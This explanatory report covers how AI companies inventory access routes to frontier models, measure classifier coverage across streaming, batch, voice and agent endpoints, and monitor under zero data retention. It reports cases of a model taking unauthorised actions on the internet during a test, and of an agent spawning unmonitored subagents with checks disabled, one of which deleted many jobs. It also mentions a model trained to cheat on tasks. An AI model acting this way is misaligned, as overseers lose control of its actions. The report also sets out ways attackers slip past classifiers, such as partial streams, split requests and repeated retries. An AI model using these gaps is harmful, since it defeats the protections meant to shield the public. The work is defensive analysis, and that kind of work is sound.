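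In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and gave it internet access on purpose. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs the model acted against real targets. A partner's row should therefore record whether the test environment can reach the internet, who checked, and who reads the transcripts while the tests are running. In the Irregular case, a row that read "classifiers off, approved, isolated network" would have satisfied an auditor, although the network was not isolated.

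**Researchers** outside the company may get models that are less restricted than the public ones. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training. If a researcher had one with the classifiers off as well, neither refusals nor filters would block a harmful answer, and the row should make that clear.

**Fine-tuned copies** are versions of a model that someone has trained further. This training can weaken refusals, deliberately or by accident, so each copy needs its own row. Anthropic's February report lists separate alignment assessments for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks whenever cheating would score well. A copy like that may be used for a few weeks and then stay on a server for a year, so its row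 should include a deletion date.

Routes created by **employees** are the hardest to list, because employees can create them faster than anyone can write them down. Anthropic did not log one employee's use of Claude, and that employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) an open-ended job on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitors did not cover those either. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

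A list of staff or their permitted tools would not have included those extra agents. A better approach would be to give each agent its own identifier and the same monitoring as whoever started it, so that it can't have fewer safeguards than its parent without approval. Anthropic says it aims to log all critical AI development activity, which would help, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive machines.

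### Where to find the routes

No single record inside a company lists every route to the model. There are at least five places to look, each built for another purpose.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway configuration | Endpoints and the settings on each | Servers that take requests directly; settings that a request can change for itself |
| Billing | Every account that pays, and how much it uses | Employees, contractors, testers and anyone else who doesn't pay |
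| Contracts | Special terms, such as ZDR, and the names of vendors and partners | Customers who signed up online; whether the software does what the contract promises |
| Network logs | Which machines connect to the model's servers | What was in the request; traffic inside another company's cloud |
| Inference servers | Every token the company's own machines generate | Who asked, unless the request carries an identifier; copies on other companies' machines |

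The gateway is the server that receives requests, checks the key and forwards them to the model. It is the natural place to start the list because the safeguards are often attached there. But an engineer may have set up a test server that sends requests directly to the model. And if a flag in the request can turn off the classifier, the endpoint's settings will show the classifier on even when it is off for some requests.

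Billing data is usually accurate because revenue depends on it, and it shows customers the product team has forgotten, such as a firm still paying for an old version of an endpoint. It is nearly useless for finding people who reach the model outside the product. Records of payments to suppliers are more helpful for that, because the company pays its contractors' employers and often its evaluation partners. The accounts department may therefore have a better list of these contractors and partners than the safety team does.

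Contracts show what the company has promised. A contract may give a customer ZDR on two endpoints while the customer's account has it on for everything, or the reverse. Comparing the contract with the account's settings can catch both mistakes. Network logs are good for finding unknown machines, but they don't show whether a classifier read the traffic.

Inference servers, the machines that run the model, produce every answer that comes from the company's own hardware, whichever route the request took. This makes them the best check on all the other sources. However, they may receive very little information about the request. This problem mostly goes away if the gateway attaches an identifier for the route and the account, and the server refuses requests without one.

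Device inventories have the same weakness, and the usual remedy is to combine several methods. The Center for Internet Security's controls call for scanning the network, listening passively for new devices and reading the logs of address assignments, in addition to keeping a list. A device that appears in one source but not another warrants investigation. A company can likewise investigate a route that appears in its network logs but not in its gateway configuration.

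### Accounting for every token

Comparing lists shows which routes exist. To find out how much traffic the safeguards miss, the company can compare quantities, much as a shop compares the cash in the till with its receipts. Suppose the inference servers generated 1,000 billion tokens last month. The classifier's log has verdicts for answers that add up to 985 billion, and approved exemptions account for another 10 billion:

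1,000 − 985 − 10 = 5 billion tokens, or 0.5%

The classifier covered 98.5% of tokens, 1% were exempt and 0.5% are unexplained. At about 1,000 tokens per answer, the unexplained tokens amount to five million answers. An attacker who needs answers to 50 harmful questions would use 50,000 tokens, or one in every hundred thousand of the unexplained tokens. The company therefore has to find out where the unexplained tokens came from, even though they are a small share of the total.

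In this example, engineers trace 2.5 billion tokens to load tests, in which a program sends made-up requests to see how the servers perform under heavy traffic. Another 1.5 billion have verdicts that arrived after the end of the month. The last 1 billion come from an old test server that still answers requests from anyone who knows its address. Finding that server justifies the exercise, even though it accounts for only 0.1% of all tokens.

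The count of generated tokens has to come from the inference servers. If the gateway supplied both this count and the classifier's log, a request that went around the gateway would be missing from both, and the difference between them would be zero.

The 985 billion should include verdicts that found nothing wrong, but not log-only verdicts.

A token can be both exempt and classified, for example when an exempt customer's traffic still passes through a classifier with a looser threshold. Such tokens should be subtracted only once. If 2 billion of the 10 billion exempt tokens also have verdicts, the two categories together account for 993 billion tokens, not 995 billion, and the remainder is 7 billion.

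Training should be listed separately. Companies train models partly by having them generate large amounts of text that no user asked for, and these tokens would dominate the calculation if included. The company can leave them out by excluding the machines that do only training. It should not rely on a label in the request, because somebody will eventually use that label for something else.

The company should also do this calculation separately for each route and each account. Counts from different systems never match exactly. If they normally differ by 0.3%, an unexplained total of 0.5% is hard to interpret and could hide a small uncovered route. In a separate calculation, that route's traffic would be 100% unexplained.

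Reconciliation can't show whether the classifier read everything it should have, such as the text in a picture, or whether an exemption is safe. During the Irregular tests, the model was breaking into real companies, but the tokens from those tests would have belonged in the exempt column, leaving none unaccounted for.

### What would have caught the contractor gap

Contractors had about 12 million exchanges a month during the gap, or 12 billion tokens a month if each exchange is assumed to use 1,000 tokens. At a company that generated 1,000 billion tokens a month, the unexplained share would have risen by 1.2 percentage points, which is hard to miss. At a company ten times the size, it would have risen by only 0.12 points, which an engineer might have dismissed as noise. Calculated for the contractor platforms alone, the unexplained share would have been 100% from the first month onward.

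This only works if the company counts exemptions from its register of approvals, not from the flag that turns the classifier off. A request with the flag but no approval has to be counted as unexplained. On the contractor platforms, every request carried the flag, so a program that relied on it would have counted all 133 million exchanges as exempt and reported no unexplained traffic.

| Method | Would it have found the gap? |
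|---|---|
| Reading the gateway's settings by endpoint | Probably not, if the flag came with each request |
| Searching the code and settings for every use of the flag | Yes |
| Customer billing | No, because contractors don't pay |
| Vendor contracts and payments | They would have shown that the route existed, but not that the classifier was off |
| Network logs | The same |
| Reviewing what the classifier had flagged | No, because the flag also stopped the logging |
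| Counting tokens without verdicts, by platform | Yes, if only named approvals count as exemptions |
| Sending a known harmful test request (a probe) | Yes, if someone sent it from a contractor's account |

Vendor payments are a more useful source than the table suggests. Checking them would not have revealed the missing classifier, but it would have put the contractor platforms on the list of routes. Someone would then have had to fill in the "safeguards on" and "last verified" fields for those platforms, which nobody had to do in the February report.

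For the API-key incident, reviewing where requests came from might not have been enough, because, according to ai.rud.is, the access ran through the vendor environment and not the production API. The inventory would have to list the models that each key is allowed to call. The server could then refuse the first request for Mythos Preview made with a rating project's key.

A company could apply the same idea to every route by having its inference servers refuse any request that doesn't match an approved row in its list, instead of writing down the routes it discovers. Anthropic already does something similar to protect model weights from theft, allowing only approved programs to run and rejecting privileged operations from unapproved locations.

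If a company refuses unknown requests, meaning those that match no approved row, a missing row would cut off a paying customer, so engineers would be tempted to approve broad rows that match almost anything. The company could start by only raising an alarm, add the missing rows, and begin refusing unknown requests a month later. It would still need the token count, because an approved row can be wrong. For example, the contractor platforms were not a secret, and a product manager asked to register them in 2025 would probably have written that the biological classifiers were on.

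## Real-time classifiers on streaming, batch and other endpoints

Even when a company correctly lists a classifier as on, the classifier can do more on some endpoints than on others. Some endpoints send text to the user while the model is still writing it, and others keep every answer on the company's servers for an hour. The same classifier with the same threshold may withhold a harmful answer on one endpoint and only cut it short on another.

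Prompts are easier to check in time than answers, because the whole prompt arrives before the model starts writing. Answers are particularly hard to check in time when the question looked innocent.

### What streaming costs

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds, and a classifier takes 0.2 seconds per check. A company could check the complete answer before sending any of it, or check and release it in 50-token pieces. It could also send each token immediately, score the answer as it grows, and stop the stream if the score crosses a threshold. Or it could send each token immediately and have a separate, slower filter check the answer, taking two seconds for each 50-token piece.

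The table shows how much text the user has received when the answer stops, depending on whether the harm becomes recognisable at token 30 or token 280.

| Method | Wait for the first words | Text released, harm recognisable at token 30 | Text released, harm recognisable at token 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then send it | 12.2 seconds | None | None |
| Check and send 50 tokens at a time | 1.2 seconds | None | 250 tokens |
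| Send at once, score every token | No added wait | About 40 tokens | About 290 tokens |
| Send at once, separate slower filter | No added wait | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |

Checking an answer in pieces works well when the harmful part comes early, as in a short answer that names one ingredient. When an answer starts harmlessly, checking in pieces is not much better than scoring every token, because both methods release the harmless-looking part. Holding back the whole answer avoids this, but few people would accept a 12-second wait before every reply.

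The separate filter also gives its first verdict only after three seconds, when the model has written 150 tokens (a little over 100 words) and any shorter answer is already finished. If a fifth of an endpoint's requests went through this filter, and 60% of those had answers under 150 tokens, the verdict would come too late for 12% of all requests. The endpoint's coverage could then be no higher than 88%, even though the classifier or filter had read everything.

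Microsoft and Amazon let cloud customers choose between these methods for content filters. These filters are the cloud companies' own, which customers can configure, and are separate from the classifiers that a model's developer builds against bioweapons. By default, Microsoft buffers the answer, filters the buffered text and sends it on in chunks if it passes. Customers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which lets text through immediately and checks it in the background. When Microsoft first announced this option, it warned that the added speed could reduce safety, and it limited the option to customers it had approved for modified filters. Its later documentation describes the asynchronous filter simply as an option that customers can choose.

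According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's filters also buffer text by default, which adds some latency but is more accurate than the asynchronous mode. AWS does not quantify either effect.

Developers have a reason to choose the faster mode, because they want their apps to feel quick. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI apps, covers the complaint that answers from Microsoft's cloud arrive slowly and in big chunks. One fix it lists from users is to switch the filter to asynchronous, which also lets unchecked text through.

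### How OpenAI holds back a stream

OpenAI can delay a streamed answer while it runs extra checks, but only when the user may be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the checks pass; otherwise the request stops before the user receives any tokens. OpenAI calls this an initial, lower-consequence measure and suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the delay.

This seems a good compromise, since only users under suspicion have to wait. But OpenAI has to suspect someone first, so a person's first harmful request may stream normally. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the extra checks read the finished answer or only the prompt. If they read only the prompt, the answer to a harmless-looking question would stream as usual.

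OpenAI also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it can block a single identified end user, though it cannot currently reverse the block. These measures may prevent further harmful answers, but they can't withhold the answers that triggered them.

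The cybersecurity checks in OpenAI's API also work mainly by suspending access. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from ZDR customers. These blocks can come in the middle of a stream, as an error with the code "cyber_policy", when the user may already have part of the answer. OpenAI is still calibrating the checks and warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

### Cutting an answer short

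Since Claude 4, Anthropic's streaming classifiers have also been able to stop an answer partway, ending the stream with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer. That advice makes sense for an honest developer, whose user would otherwise be left with half an explanation, but someone who wants the text has no reason to follow it.

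Anthropic's fallback feature lets developers have a refused request retried on another model, usually a less capable one. If the classifier stops the first model partway through an answer, a streaming user keeps what that model wrote, and the second model continues from there. On a non-streaming request, the API leaves out the partial answer and the second model starts afresh.

In both modes, a refusal comes back with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will miss refusals. A company monitoring its own endpoints has the same problem, because the error rate wouldn't change if a faulty update switched off the classifier on one of them. The classifier's refusals there would drop to zero, but the company would notice only if it counted refusals separately for each endpoint. It should count only the classifier's refusals,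 since the model can also decline requests itself in ordinary text.

Bills are not a reliable count of refusals either. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it refuses before any output, partly to make mass attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive, but it does not charge for cyber requests refused at the same point. It says it charges in the categories where it has measured few false positives. This suggests that its cyber classifier blocks more harmless requests than its biology classifier does, so pressure to loosen the cyber classifier is probably strongest on routes that carry a lot of security work.

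### Batch and background jobs

Anthropic has time to run a slower classifier on batch jobs because it has the complete answers before the customer receives any of them. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can contain up to 100,000 requests, and most batches finish within an hour. Customers can collect the results when every request has finished or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

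A company could even search for patterns across all 100,000 requests in a batch before releasing the results, while on a chat endpoint most of the answers are already out by the time a pattern appears. Anthropic could also review batches later, because it doesn't offer zero data retention for them and keeps the results available for 29 days. Batch could therefore be a company's best-covered endpoint, but the company has to connect its classifiers to it. If engineers built the classifier into the code that streams answers, they would have to connect it separately for batch jobs.

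The drawback of batches is that they can run overnight with nobody watching, whereas a person in a chat notices a wrongly blocked question within seconds and may complain. Anthropic returns a refused batch item with the result "succeeded", and only the stop reason shows the refusal, so a program that checks only for success will save an empty answer. Batches don't support Anthropic's automatic fallback, and an item with fallback turned on returns an error. A count of errors would therefore include that harmless settings mistake but leave out a blocked question about a virus.

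If a company took seven days to move from warnings to a cut-off, as OpenAI usually does with GPT-5, a customer could also finish many batches before being cut off. It would be better to count the flags within each batch and hold all of its results for review if there are too many.

A background job is one long request that a customer's program starts and checks on later. If the company withholds the answer until the job ends, it can screen the answer as thoroughly as a batch result. If the program can read the answer while it is being generated, the endpoint should count as streaming.

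### Speech and images

A text classifier can't process audio, so on a voice endpoint the company has to transcribe the conversation or use a classifier built for audio. Transcription takes time, and people notice even short pauses when they talk. But the 600-token answer in the example, about 450 words, would take only 12 seconds to generate and about three minutes to say aloud.

If the system writes text first and then turns it into speech, the company can check the whole answer while the voice is still on the opening sentences. This works only if the company sends the sound no faster than the user hears it. If it sends everything at once, the unchecked part is already on the user's device, which may not carry out a command to delete it.

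Safeguards that depend on knowing the user may not carry over to voice. Developers who send OpenAI an identifier for each end user in chat have to send it again when they open a voice session. If they don't, a person OpenAI has blocked in chat is anonymous on the voice endpoint.

Generated images are easier to check, because an unfinished image is of little use and the company can check the finished file before sending it. If the endpoint also sends rough previews, the company has to check those too. When a user sends an image, the classifier should receive the same version as the model. Some of Anthropic's models shrink large images, which may make small print illegible or make text legible that was not legible in the original.

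### Tools and long sessions

Agents read a lot of text that the user never typed. A hosted tool, such as a web search that runs on the model company's servers, may give the model twenty pages to read in response to one short question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on that model check every request and everything the model reads, including search results, files and saved memories. A classifier that read only the user's messages could run on every request and still miss most of what went into the model.

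Cutting off an answer doesn't reverse what a tool has already done. Anthropic's retry instructions cover cases where an answer is refused after a hosted tool has run and returned its result. A completed web search does little harm, but a command run on someone's server might be harmful. Safeguards therefore have to check calls to tools that change things before those tools run.

OpenAI tells developers whose API agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against what they have authorised, pause risky calls for human approval, and refuse all calls if the review system is down. In Codex, its own coding tool, OpenAI supplies a sandbox that limits what the agent can access. It describes both the sandbox and the developer's review of tool calls as separate from the API's cyber safeguards, which also differ from those in Codex. An agent built on the API may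 therefore have no limits on its actions except those its developer has added.

Checking long sessions can take a lot of compute. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each of 200 steps. A classifier that reads only the new text processes 200,000 tokens in total. One that rereads the whole session at every step processes 20.1 million, about a hundred times as many, although reusing earlier computation would reduce the work. The company will be tempted to let the classifier read only the last few steps, which would miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking steps.

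Anthropic's classifiers apparently take earlier turns into account, because developers who continue after a refusal without removing or rewording the refused turn get more refusals. Once a developer removes or rewords that turn, only a review of stored traffic can show that the same account was refused an hour earlier.

A refusal can also be hard to recognise in an agent session. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, which runs agents for customers, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. The stop reason may be "end_turn", the same as when the agent finishes normally, and the field for refusal details is sometimes empty.

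Settings don't always pass from an agent to the subagents it starts. For example, Anthropic's fallback setting does not carry over to calls that a tool makes to the model. Fallback is a convenience for customers, not a safeguard, but a company that turns on a safeguard with a per-request setting could lose it in the same way.

### The same model in an app and through an API

When the Fable 5 classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an Opus model by default and the user sees a notice. In the API, the developer gets a refusal unless they have set up fallback. The app's user therefore still gets an answer, even though the classifier may have blocked the same request in both places.

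That answer comes from a model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's broad biology classifiers because it is less capable of the long research projects that worry Anthropic most. This is reasonable if the judgement about Opus 5 is right, but it means the company should calculate coverage for the model that wrote the answer, not the one the user picked. After an API request falls back, Anthropic may send the rest of that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those requests don't need a verdict from the Fable 5 classifiers and won't have one.

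Exemptions also differ across plans and platforms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber classifiers for approved security professionals. API customers assign the exemption to a particular workspace and Enterprise customers assign it to particular roles, but on a Team plan it applies to every user, including those who do no security work. The program generally requires human review of automated flags, which Anthropic could not do for Amazon Bedrock customers as of October 2026.

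Routes can also run different versions of a classifier. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its apps and on its own developer platform, with the cloud platforms "to follow". Until the cloud platforms were updated, test results for one version might not have applied to the other. The older version may not have been weaker, since Anthropic has been trying to reduce false positives. Anthropic's regular comparison of what its platforms block would also show differences during such a period, so anyone reading the results needs to know which version each platform is running.

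### The launch-week bug

For a few days after Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, a bug weakened its rewriting defence against distillation on one deployment surface. Distillation means collecting a model's outputs on a large scale to train a competing model. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Fable 5 writes short passages of visible reasoning between tool calls, and these are valuable as training material. As a defence, Anthropic passes those between 50 and 500 tokens long through a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaces them with shorter paraphrases.

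ai.rud.is does not name the surface or the cause. The paraphrasing needs a complete passage, so the servers have to hold the text back and swap in the new version before sending it. A mistake in the streaming code for one product could break that step without affecting the others, but this is only a guess.

A few days is a short time for someone who needs weeks of help with a weapon, but it may be long enough for distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the copied model improves on tests of dangerous skills. Collecting that many in three days takes two to three a minute, which a group with several accounts could manage. When Anthropic trained models on real transcripts to test the defences, the models improved less on coding and cyber tests if the defences were in place. The biology results were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences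 "not yet highly robust". The bug therefore weakened a partial protection, a much smaller failure than the eleven months without biological classifiers on the contractor platforms.

Both failures affected only some routes. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have bypassed Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had reached the model by a route that avoided the classifiers, rather than found a jailbreak.

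### What to record for each endpoint

For a real-time classifier, a company's inventory also has to describe how the classifier works on each endpoint. The table shows what a hypothetical company might record for four endpoints.

| Fact | Streaming chat | Batch | Voice | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier reads | Prompt, history, files, answer | Prompt and complete answer | Transcript of both sides | Last 20 steps, with tool results |
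| When it can act | Every 50 tokens | Before results go out | Not known | Before each tool call |
| Most output sent before the first verdict | None | None | Not known | None |
| What a block does | Ends the stream | Leaves that answer empty | Ends the session | Pauses the agent |
| How a block appears in the log | Stop reason | Stop reason, result marked "succeeded" | Error | Session idle |
| What the customer can change | May choose asynchronous filtering | Nothing | Nothing | Which tools the agent has |
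| Who has exemptions | Two workspaces | None | None | One workspace |
| Classifier version | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In the column for streaming chat, the company has recorded that no text goes out before the classifier's first verdict. This is false for customers who choose asynchronous filtering, so the chat endpoint needs two columns, one for each setting, with the share of traffic in each.

The agent column lists "Last 20 steps", so the company should test tasks that spread a harmful project over more than 20 steps. The batch classifier is a version behind, so results from the other endpoints don't apply to it. The company should update it or test it separately.

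The company knows that a classifier checks the transcripts of voice traffic, but not whether it returns a result before the user hears the answer. Until someone measures the delay, the company should count voice traffic as not covered by the blocking classifier.

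## What zero data retention takes away from monitoring

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still run real-time classifiers, but it loses most of what it could do after sending the response. How much it loses depends on which records it still keeps, and these differ between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the provider can no longer do

Suppose a classifier flags a request for code that breaks into a hospital's appointment system. If the provider keeps the text of requests, a reviewer can read this one alongside the customer's others and may find that a security firm is testing the system with the hospital's permission. Without the text, the reviewer has only an account name, a time and a flag, and can't tell from these whether the customer is a security firm or a criminal.

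With ZDR, the provider also can't search old traffic with a better classifier, because it has no stored traffic to search. Suppose customers sent 1,000 harmful requests last month, the classifier caught 900, and an improved version would have caught 980. Running the new version over stored traffic would find about 80 requests that the old one missed, and the accounts that sent them. Outages raise the same problem. Anthropic could look for misuse after the eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms because it still had the transcripts. If a ZDR customer's requests had skipped the classifiers for eleven months, Anthropic would have had almost no way to estimate the harm.

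Anthropic lets an organisation with ZDR switch on retention for one workspace (a subdivision of its account), but this stores only requests sent after the change. Ordinary customers' logs are limited too, since a 30-day log covers only about a sixth of a six-month project.

The provider also can't compare the content of different requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that evaluating interactions individually is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse.

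Even if the provider doesn't store the conversation, a classifier can reread everything said so far, because the developer has to resend the earlier turns with each new request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells ZDR customers to do this when they can't use its server-held threads. But the developer decides what to send, so an attacker can easily keep earlier questions from the classifier by starting a new conversation for each one.

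### What the provider still has

Anthropic says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR so that it can enforce its usage policy. OpenAI appears to keep them too, but this has to be inferred. It says ZDR excludes "customer content" from its abuse-monitoring logs, which seems to leave the classifier outputs in. It also limits ZDR customers' access when their suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, which would be hard to do without some record of earlier flags. An auditor should ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

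ZDR may remove more monitoring at other companies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party page that compares providers' terms, quotes Mistral AI as permitting abuse monitoring on its APIs except "when zero data retention has been activated". If the quotation is accurate and current, ZDR at Mistral may switch off automated monitoring as well as storage.

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years, so a reviewer there might be able to read the hospital request. OpenAI staff can't review ZDR customers' content, apart from certain images. Neither company can go back and check unflagged text for misuse that its classifiers missed.

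Account metadata, including billing records and usage statistics, also remains available. It can be enough to catch some thefts of customers' keys, which Anthropic describes as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If a bank has used a key in office hours for a year and requests on that key suddenly rise tenfold on a Sunday, the provider should call the bank. A thief who keeps to the bank's usual hours and volume would probably go unnoticed, although anyone reading the requests would see that they had nothing to do with banking.

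Under ZDR, metadata contains less information about the end user. Anthropic rejects requests that ZDR customers send directly from a web browser, so a customer's web app has to pass them through its own server. Anthropic then sees that server's network address instead of the user's. Customers can supply the missing information by sending Anthropic a profile of each end user, which contains no prompts and which Anthropic stores even under ZDR, or by attaching OpenAI's equivalent, the safety identifier. Otherwise the provider can count flags only for the customer as a whole.

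### OpenAI's retention settings

In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation described five basic arrangements for API data. (OpenAI has also begun to offer ZDR with Private Safety Processing, an automated check of logs that the customer holds.)

| Setting | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and, in some cases, staff |
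| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Nobody |
| ZDR | None | Nobody |
| Private Retention | Encrypted prompts and answers | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Prompts and answers that classifiers flag | Automated systems and staff |

OpenAI can keep data beyond the default period if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm.

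Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR, which both need OpenAI's approval, remove the same text from the abuse logs. They differ in how they treat application state, OpenAI's term for data it stores to make its products work, such as a saved conversation that a developer wants to continue later. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves features that use this data available, while ZDR forces the storage option off on the two main endpoints for generating answers. A safety team estimating how much traffic it can't review should therefore count customers on both, because counting only ZDR contracts would make its coverage figure too high.

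OpenAI can impose the other two settings. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer, with advance written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". The notice is fair to an honest customer, but it lets a dishonest one stop or go elsewhere before OpenAI has stored anything. The notice matters less if the suspect is one of the customer's users, or someone who stole the customer's key, because they may never hear about it.

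Safety Retention stores only what the classifiers detect. It would let a reviewer settle the hospital case, but it wouldn't help with a request the classifiers didn't flag. Private Retention is better for that because, on at least two endpoints, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests for automated review as well as the flagged ones. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample, and a small one is unlikely to include enough of any one person's requests to show a pattern.

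### The exception for child abuse images

OpenAI can keep an image flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Private Retention. The company says the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind.

This exception works under ZDR because a reviewer can act on a single image without knowing what else the customer sent or why. Many of the images are also already known. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic counted 12,614 reports from hash matching on its own services and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of already identified images, so about 86% of these reports involved no judgement by a model.

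Nobody has a comparable list for weapons. A student and an attacker may ask the same question about growing a virus, and the wording may be new each time. Storing every flagged biology question would therefore capture a lot of legitimate research, which many ZDR customers presumably want to prevent. Anthropic's ZDR terms already allow it to keep flagged chats on any subject, so its customers have accepted some of this storage.

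### Which endpoints follow which setting

OpenAI lists 28 endpoints. Thirteen are eligible for zero data retention, and only three are eligible for Private or Safety Retention. The table shows seven of the 28.

| Endpoint | Abuse log by default | Application state | ZDR | Private or Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Completions (an older text endpoint) | 30 days | None | Yes | No |
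| Realtime (live speech) | 30 days | None | Yes | No |
| Audio transcription | None | None | Yes | No |
| Batches | 30 days | Until deleted | No | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until deleted | No | No |
| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted | No | No |

**Abuse log by default.** "30 days" means that OpenAI can review ordinary customers' prompts and answers for that long. OpenAI leaves the content of customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring out of these logs on every endpoint. "None" for transcription means that no customer's recordings are available for later review. That is probably a small risk, since the endpoint only returns what somebody said, but a company should record it as 0% coverage for offline monitoring.

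**Application state.** An endpoint marked "No" in the ZDR column isn't necessarily monitored. If a ZDR customer submits a batch, the prompts may stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them, but they still aren't in the abuse log. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its safety systems may search stored batches. Even if they may, someone misusing the endpoint can delete a batch as soon as the results arrive. So storing the batch reduces the customer's privacy and may not help the safety team.

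For chat completions, "Yes" in both the ZDR column and the last column means that OpenAI can offer a customer ZDR and later move that customer to a setting with some storage. Completions and realtime have "Yes" and then "No", and the "No" can mean two things. A customer moved to Safety Retention may fall back to ordinary 30-day logging on those endpoints, which would give OpenAI more data than it asked for. Or the setting may not work there, in which case a customer under investigation could switch from chat completions to the older completions endpoint and leave no text behind. Someone at OpenAI could settle this by sending a test request to each endpoint from an account on Safety Retention and checking whether it appears in the log.

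Customers can also move in and out of ZDR without changing their contract. At OpenAI, each project can have its own setting. At Anthropic, ZDR doesn't cover data used in batches or in code run on Anthropic's servers, and the API mostly doesn't block such requests. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code by default, so a developer who updates the tool may take all searches out of ZDR without seeing an error. By contrast, customers with health-data agreements get an error for most features that their agreement doesn't cover. To know what share of its traffic is under ZDR, a provider therefore has to record the setting that applied to each request, because a list of contracts will include some requests that aren't under ZDR and miss some that are.

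### OpenAI's extra blocking for ZDR customers

OpenAI makes up for some of the missing logs by blocking more. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it used signals about each user to spot suspicious activity and moved suspects to a less capable model. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, it replaced that approach with one based on the customer's retention setting. It blocked individual high-risk messages from zero-retention customers, while for everyone else it monitored use and acted against malicious users afterwards. Customers in either group could also lose access if their accounts passed a threshold of flagged content.

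The checks start with a fast classifier that checks whether a text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model rates how dangerous it is. OpenAI classifies large-scale scanning and research into new exploits as "high risk dual use", and stealing credentials or data from someone else's systems as harmful.

As a result, it is unclear whether safeguards are weaker or stronger for ZDR customers. They are stronger against a single blatant request, such as one for working ransomware, because an ordinary customer may get the whole answer and be penalized later.

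The lack of logs is a bigger problem for ambiguous requests. Whether a request is dual-use or harmful often depends on who owns the target, which a single request may not reveal. Staff can sometimes check, but OpenAI limits manual review to non-ZDR services. For ZDR customers, the classifier has less information, so it will either let some attacks through or block some honest security work. Customers can appeal if OpenAI has limited their access by mistake, but they may then have to show OpenAI the kind of material that the ZDR contract was meant to keep private.

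In March 2026, safeguards were weakest for ZDR customers enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for vetted security professionals. OpenAI did not apply the message-level blocks to these customers. They had passed an identity check, but someone who stole one of their keys would also have avoided the blocks, and OpenAI would have had no text to review later. The trained refusals and the account thresholds still applied.

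OpenAI has since reduced this risk in ways that don't require access to content. It says approval for Trusted Access doesn't automatically include ZDR, so staff can refuse to grant both. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also give OpenAI a list of permitted network addresses before they send requests, so a stolen key should not work from any other address.

### Three hundred attempts

Classifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can wait for one. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly passes 0.5% of harmful requests, and an attacker keeps sending variations of the same question. The chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

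1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78

Someone running a simple script for an afternoon will probably get past a classifier that blocks 99.5% of harmful requests. On average, the first success comes after about 199 blocked requests. If the provider counts the blocks and closes the account, the attacker's chances fall sharply.

| Account closed after | Chance that an attempt succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 5 blocked requests | 2.5% |
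| 10 blocked requests | 4.9% |
| 50 blocked requests | 22% |
| Never, and the attacker stops at 300 attempts | 78% |

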